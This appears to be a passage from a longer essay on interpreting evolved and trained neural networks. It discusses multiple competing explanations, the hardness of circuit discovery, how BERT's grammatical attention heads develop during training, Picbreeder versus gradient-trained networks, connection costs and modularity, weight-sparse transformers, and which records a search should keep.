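One reply is that several explanations can all be useful. If each one lets an engineer predict what the network will do and how to change it, the engineer may not care which is correct. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point to a dispute over DAS. Critics showed that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, in which case the explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Its defenders answered, among other things, that the explanation still lets people predict and control the network.

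A perfect score can mislead, as a small example shows. Suppose one neuron holds $a + b + c$, another holds $a + b - c$, and only the first feeds the output. Replacing the sum of the two neurons with its value from a different run, while keeping their difference, changes the output exactly as replacing $a + b$ should. The explanation that the two neurons together store $a + b$, and that the network adds $c$ later, correctly predicts this result. But the first neuron already holds the finished sum, and the second does nothing. Anyone who used the explanation to repair the network would wrongly expect damage to the second neuron to matter.

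This suggests testing explanations on further predictions before accepting that they are equally good. Many of the 45,543 interpretations would presumably disagree about some ablation, or about inputs between 0 and 1. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single out one answer in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one because it involves one more neuron. They suggest combining many kinds of evidence and using stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They concede that their networks are tiny, but reply that somebody would have to show why the problem should disappear in larger ones.

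### When finding a circuit takes too long

Computing time also limits what any method can find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many circuit discovery problems are computationally hard. No known method is guaranteed to solve any of these hard problems quickly on every large network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

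An analyst can find a circuit from which no single connection can be removed by deleting harmless connections one by one until no harmless ones are left. For the 70 connections of Beer's agent, this takes at most 70 + 69 + … + 1 = 2,485 tests. But the result may be much larger than the smallest circuit that works, and a different order of deletions may give a different circuit. The analyst might have to test nearly every combination of connections to be certain of finding the smallest one by trial.

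Results of this kind concern the worst case, so they don't show that a particular network is difficult to analyse. They also don't rule out methods with guarantees, which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to provide for automated circuit discovery. If hard problems have no algorithm that is fast in every case, as is usually believed, such methods must either be slow on some networks or solve an easier problem.

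### What carries over to evolved designs

Some of these methods can't be used on every searched design. Activation patching requires saving a part's state and writing it back, which is easy in a simulated controller or a cellular automaton. Thompson and Layzell couldn't do this with the tone discriminator because they never located the state that stores the length of the pulse. Attribution patching and DAS also need gradients, which networks of logic gates don't have. Sparse autoencoders need many recorded activations and are meant for networks that pack many features into their neurons, so they would be of little use on a controller with 14 neurons. They would be much more useful on Disco103 or a trained network with a searched architecture.

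A method's failures on planted mechanisms probably carry over to evolved systems better than its successes do. The circuits in *Tracr* and *InterpBench* are separate from their surroundings because people designed them that way, and there is no reason to expect the same of evolved circuits. A method that misses these separate circuits is unlikely to find one whose parts each do several jobs.

Designs produced by search should also admit multiple explanations, since Méloux and colleagues counted explanations of finished networks, and their method does not depend on how the networks got their weights. Many evolved controllers are closer in size to Méloux and colleagues' XOR network than to a language model. Hampton and Adami, for example, label the cells of *Stochastic A* as inverters and ORs, and other labels might fit the same eight inputs. The particle account of the cellular automata faced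 a harder test because it had to predict the scores of several different rules.

No benchmark in this group contains an evolved design with a known mechanism. Researchers could make such designs by compiling a known program into a network and then running a search that keeps any mutation that doesn't change the score. Over thousands of generations, the tidy layout would break down and idle or redundant parts would accumulate. The researchers would have to check periodically that the network still used the original mechanism, since the search could replace it with another. They could then give the final network to analysts who had seen neither the program nor the mutations.

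## How the search history shapes a design and helps to read it

In that experiment, the analysts would get only the final network. Most people who study language models also work mainly from the final network, and Naomi Saphra, who studies how these models develop during training, thinks this often misleads them. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) argues that anyone who ignores how a system developed will find it hard to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis". She writes that Europeans agreed for centuries that a cuckoo's egg was an honour for the bird that hatched it. Knowing that brood parasites evolved to exploit the host bird changes how we interpret its devotion.

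### Leftovers, side effects and scaffolding

Saphra takes several warnings from biology. A part of a trained model may have helped early in training and be useless now, like the human tailbone. It may also be a side effect that never helped. A part that does nothing today may still have been necessary for another part to develop, as simple light sensing had to come before a complex eye.

Some neurons in image classifiers, for example, respond strongly to only one kind of picture, such as cats. It would be natural to assume that the network needs them. But in September 2025 Saphra told Quanta Magazine, in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, that performance improves if researchers stop these neurons from developing. (Omkar Ranadive and colleagues found that networks do need such neurons, but only for a while near the start of training.)

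Researchers usually check what a part does by switching it off in the finished network. Saphra doubts that this is enough, because the network never trained without the part and may fail for reasons that have little to do with the part's job. Suppose a network's output is $u + a - b$, where $u$ does the useful work, and $a$ and $b$ are leftovers from early training that always equal each other. If both are 3, switching off $a$ alone lowers the output by 3, so $a$ looks important, even though switching off both $a$ and $b$ leaves the output unchanged.

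Saphra nearly made this kind of mistake. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times and found that the results formed clusters, which handled new kinds of text differently. They suspected that some runs had become trapped in the worse cluster, but those runs might have been moving more slowly towards the better one. The finished models fitted both explanations, so the researchers examined copies saved during training. Models near the centre of either cluster had become more closely tied to it over time, although some others moved to the better one.

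### Attention heads that follow grammar

Saphra's most detailed case concerns BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Each of its attention layers contains several heads, which work in parallel and each distribute attention over the words differently. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues noticed that some heads track grammatical relations. When BERT has to fill in the verb in "the bird builds nests", one head attends mostly to the subject, "bird", and another to the object, "nests". The same year, Elena Voita and colleagues found that removing such heads does more damage than removing others.

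In a blog post, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra reports a comparison of 25 separately trained models of BERT's type. There was no significant correlation between how closely a model's heads follow grammar and how well the model handles grammar. So finding heads that follow grammar is weaker evidence than it seems that BERT relies on them for grammar.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) therefore studied BERT during training. BERT learns by gradient descent, without random mutations or rival candidates to select from, and Saphra herself says that gradient descent is not literally evolution. The case is still relevant to searched designs because training, like evolution, builds on whatever is already there and can leave behind parts that have lost their use.

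The researchers trained BERT three times from different random weights. At intervals they checked how often the heads' strongest attention linked words that a grammatical analysis also links. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, each with only one acceptable sentence. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

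In all three runs, the heads abruptly began to follow grammar about 20,000 steps into training. The BLiMP score jumped almost immediately afterwards. BERT's prediction error fell steeply throughout this period, which ended by about step 30,000.

One thing can precede another without causing it, so the researchers also interfered with training. They added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\,\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j).$$

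Here $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ measures the strongest attention any head gives to the pair. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically related words, and a negative one rewards it. The table shows averages of three runs after 100,000 steps, and a lower loss is better.

| Attention to related words | Loss | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
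| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the penalty stayed on throughout training, the heads never formed and the model's grammatical ability never jumped. Angelica Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads are necessary for handling complex grammar, but the average score supports a weaker claim. Since guessing scores 0.5, the suppressed model kept about 70% of ordinary BERT's advantage over guessing. The researchers also acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the missing abilities.

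Another problem is that the penalty discourages every head from attending strongly to related words. The model may therefore do worse because it can't use the words it needs, whether or not specialised heads are the best way to use them. Penalising attention between the same number of unrelated neighbouring words would help to separate these explanations.

Rewarding the heads did not improve grammar, and it made the model much worse at predicting words. Perhaps the heads only need to reach a certain strength, and extra strength makes no difference. That would explain why Saphra found no correlation among 25 finished models, which may all have passed that point.

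The effect of the penalty depended heavily on when the researchers lifted it. Under suppression, BERT's loss began to fall quickly at about step 6,000, apparently because the model had found a different strategy. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before then, the heads appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model was slightly better at predicting words, though this advantage stopped being significant with longer training. If they waited too long, the heads never properly formed. The models were worst when the researchers lifted the penalty while the change was under way. Ordinary BERT contains only the outcome of this competition between strategies, so removing heads from it would not reveal that the strategies had competed.

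### What can be settled without the history

Someone who thinks the finished system is enough can accept all this and reply that it concerns how BERT learned. To find out whether BERT uses the heads now, we should intervene on the finished network. Even the cancelling leftovers in the earlier example can be found without the history, because switching off $a$ and $b$ together exposes them, provided the analyst thinks of testing that pair.

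Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) provide the best recent evidence for this view. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do a given task with everything else clamped at its average value. The circuit they found did the task, and removing only this circuit made performance collapse, so the network had no second circuit to fall back on.

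One task was to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and with two if it contains another list. The model has a channel that detects opening brackets. One head averages this channel over all the text so far, and a second head applies a threshold to the average. In a ten-token text, a flat list has one opening bracket and an average of 0.1, while a nested list has two and an average of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them.

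One can predict two odd mistakes from this explanation without knowing how training produced the circuit. In a nested list of 20 tokens, the average is only 0.1, so the model should close it as if it were flat. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the list look nested. Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the complete model, and ordinary models of similar ability also made the first one.

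Interventions on a finished network can show what a part does now and whether the network depends on it, but not whether training could have reached the same ability without the part. Nor do they show why the part is there, which in a searched design depends on which of its effects the search selected for. Interfering with training can answer those questions, but the result is weaker evidence about the original network, because a model trained without the part is a different model.

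Saphra concedes that some claims need no history. She writes that it was obvious even to ancient people that eyes see, hearts pump blood and "brains are refrigerators". The last example is a joke, but it weakens the concession because it shows that a claim can seem obvious and still be false.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Gao's group chose their training method to make the models readable. This suggests that history also matters because, of two designs that do exactly the same thing, one may be much harder to read because of how it was produced.

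Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared such a pair in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was generated by a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The site showed a user 15 pictures, and the user chose one or more as parents of the next 15. The networks started small and grew as mutations changed their weights and occasionally added neurons or connections. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from, and nobody had to aim for anything in particular. One of the resulting pictures was a skull.

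The researchers then trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. They rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, gave this architecture new random weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps. The trained network's skull looks identical to the evolved network's.

Each neuron in these networks has one value per pixel, so an analyst can display its activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The gradient-trained network is a patchwork, and nothing in it seems symmetric until the final layer.

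In a weight sweep, the researchers change one weight in small steps and redraw the picture each time. One weight in the Picbreeder skull opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In a Picbreeder apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Weight sweeps of the gradient-trained skull break the symmetry and produce meaningless distortions.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Picbreeder networks can include a neuron that computes

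$$g(x) = 2e^{-x^2} - 1,$$

where $x$ is the horizontal distance from the middle. At $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$ this gives the same value, 0.56. If all later neurons work from $g(x)$, the height and the distance from the centre, the two sides must match, and no change to a later weight can break the symmetry. If a network instead draws the two sides with separate weights, changing one of them alters one side only. (The skull is slightly lopsided, so some of its neurons must also distinguish left from right.)

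Picbreeder's records show that the symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36 of the skull's ancestry, long before any picture looked like a skull. A rough face with eyes and a mouth came next, and the later pictures inherited both. Gradient descent optimized directly for the skull, so nothing favored finding the symmetry first.

The ancestry explains how the two networks came to differ, but an analyst could find the difference without it, because the sweeps require only the finished network.

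### How far the comparison goes

The comparison covers only three of the thousands of pictures that Picbreeder users found: a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues also chose the published sweeps to show each network at its best, though they describe these as broadly typical and have released all the others.

A trained network might be well organised in ways that single neurons don't reveal, since a feature can be spread over several of them. The researchers looked for such organisation by plotting each layer's main directions of variation and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The gradient-trained skull still lost its shape, while the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways.

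Human selection is harder to deal with. Users judged the pictures by eye, and people like symmetry. They also chose among mutants, which differ from their parents by small changes to the weights, much like the steps of a sweep. A network whose mutants still look like something gives users more pictures worth choosing, so they probably selected for such networks without knowing it. The other network's training did not reward this.

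Evolution doesn't guarantee a tidy network either. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without people, using finished Picbreeder pictures as targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues suspect that having a fixed goal makes networks less tidy. But this experiment introduced the goal and removed the people at the same time, so we can't tell from it which of these mattered.

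The evolved skull network also has fewer connections than the other, which started with random weights on every possible connection between neighbouring layers. Gradient descent failed in all three attempts to train the sparser original architecture. Some of the mess may therefore come from the extra connections. Training the dense network with a penalty on connections and repeating the sweeps would test this.

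Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are disorganised in the same way. They report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong. GPT-4 gets both right. That improvement doesn't show whether GPT-4 has one way of adding or several, since the two skulls in their own comparison also look the same from outside.

### Charging for connections

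There is better evidence that limiting connections changes how a design is organised. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image both contained an "object", meaning one of a set of patterns. An engineer would probably check each side separately and then combine the answers.

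In half of the experiments, the search scored networks only on how many of the 256 possible inputs they got right. In the other half, it also penalized them for their connections, more heavily for long ones. It applied this penalty only a quarter of the time, so performance remained more important. Each version had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

The researchers measured modularity with a quantity called $Q$. For a network divided into clusters, $Q$ is the share of connections that lie inside the clusters minus the share expected by chance. If a network has two clusters with five connections inside each and one between them, 10 of the 11 connections, or 91%, are inside a cluster. About 50% would be expected by chance, so $Q$ is about 0.41.

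| Median or share of runs | Performance only | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| One node solves the left side and another the right | 0% | 39% |
| Inputs answered correctly | 98% | 100% |

The third row is the most useful to an analyst because, in those networks, one can find a node whose output is the complete answer to half of the problem. Clune and colleagues say that such modularity makes evolved networks easier to understand. They did not ask anyone to interpret the networks, but the claim is plausible for a problem that divides so neatly.

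The modular networks also adapted faster. When the researchers took perfect networks and changed the question to whether *either* side contained an object, the networks evolved with a cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, while the others needed 65. For the reverse change, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations.

Without a penalty on connections, a search has no reason to favour modular networks, because networks with perfect scores exist at every level of modularity. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not make networks more modular, and neither did replacing the penalty with a random number. Penalising the number of connections, regardless of their length, worked about as well as the original penalty. Modularity is a by-product here, since the search never scored it.

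Other researchers had already evolved modular networks by repeatedly switching between tasks with shared subproblems. At most, this produces about as much modularity as the connection cost does. Someone who finds two clear modules in an evolved network therefore can't tell which of these histories produced them.

In longer searches, penalizing designs for each part they contain may remove parts that would have become useful later. The checkerboard in the cellular automata had no effect on fitness when it first appeared, and the search for Lion deliberately allowed redundant statements.

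### The price of readable language models

The zeros in Gao's models work similarly, although gradient descent trains the remaining weights. After every training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

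Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that was equally good at predicting code, and looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. The one that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the surviving weights can be understood individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

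Connection costs improved the performance of Clune's networks, but in the language models, making more weights zero while keeping the total number fixed gave smaller circuits and worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that such models will ever match the best ordinary ones.

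The difference probably comes from the tasks. The eight-pixel task splits into two halves and needs few connections, so the penalty on connections mostly removed unnecessary ones. Predicting code depends on many regularities, and the model has to represent each of them.

Even in these models, the circuits were not always easy to read. Gao and colleagues chose three because they looked simple, and spent about a day explaining each. The channels in the bracket counter have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think that circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

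They also tried using a sparse model to read an ordinary one, by training the two together with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second attempt, on colons at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. If this works more widely, engineers could run the ordinary model and use the sparse one to explain it.

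### What a search should record

It is better to save the designs themselves, with their parents and the mutations that separate them, than only the best score in each generation, which is not much use to an analyst. The analyst can then run an ancestor and remove parts of it. Researchers learned this way that the checkerboard had once been neutral, and Thompson and Layzell found that the first ancestor of their chip to respond to frequency did so by a visible oscillation.

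The analyst also has to recognise the same part in different generations. Picbreeder's algorithm, NEAT, makes this easy by giving every new gene a number, which copies of the gene keep in later generations. NEAT's inventors added the numbers to match genes when two networks breed, but the numbers also show when each connection first appeared.

Storage is rarely a good reason for throwing away a search's history. All the strings in Thompson's run, 50 of 1,800 bits in each of 5,000 generations, would take up about 56 megabytes. Large networks need more space. BERT has about 110 million weights, so one copy takes roughly 440 megabytes, and a copy every 1,000 steps up to step 300,000 would need about 130 gigabytes. Saving fewer copies can hide the order in which things developed. With one every 50,000 steps, BERT's grammatical heads and its grammatical ability would seem to appear together, so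 nobody could tell which came first.

The record should also include the conditions of each test. The order in which the food and the poison appeared would have explained why the networks ignored their senses, and a note of the equipment in the room would have helped explain Layzell's oscillators. If the score combines several measurements, it makes sense to save each one separately. It also makes sense to score some candidates repeatedly, to show how large an improvement has to be before it needs an explanation. When a language model writes the mutations, the prompts are part of the history too, including any hints that people added.

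One run is not enough to distinguish what a task requires from what happened by chance. Clune and colleagues publicly archived their experimental data, along with the source code, analysis scripts and a video of networks changing over the generations. Such records are much less commonly available for large language models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share copies of a model saved partway through training, and that access to more than one run is rarer still. In her essay for The Gradient, she recommends the public models Pythia, MultiBERTs and Mistral, which include such copies, and suggests testing new interpretation methods on several of them.

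An analyst may be able to regenerate the whole history of a search that runs entirely in software from its code, its settings and the starting value of its random number generator, as long as the software still runs. The analyst could then also restart the search from any point with one part suppressed, as Chen's group did with BERT. Thompson's search can't be repeated exactly, because the chip, its temperature and the noise in each measurement all affected which circuits survived.
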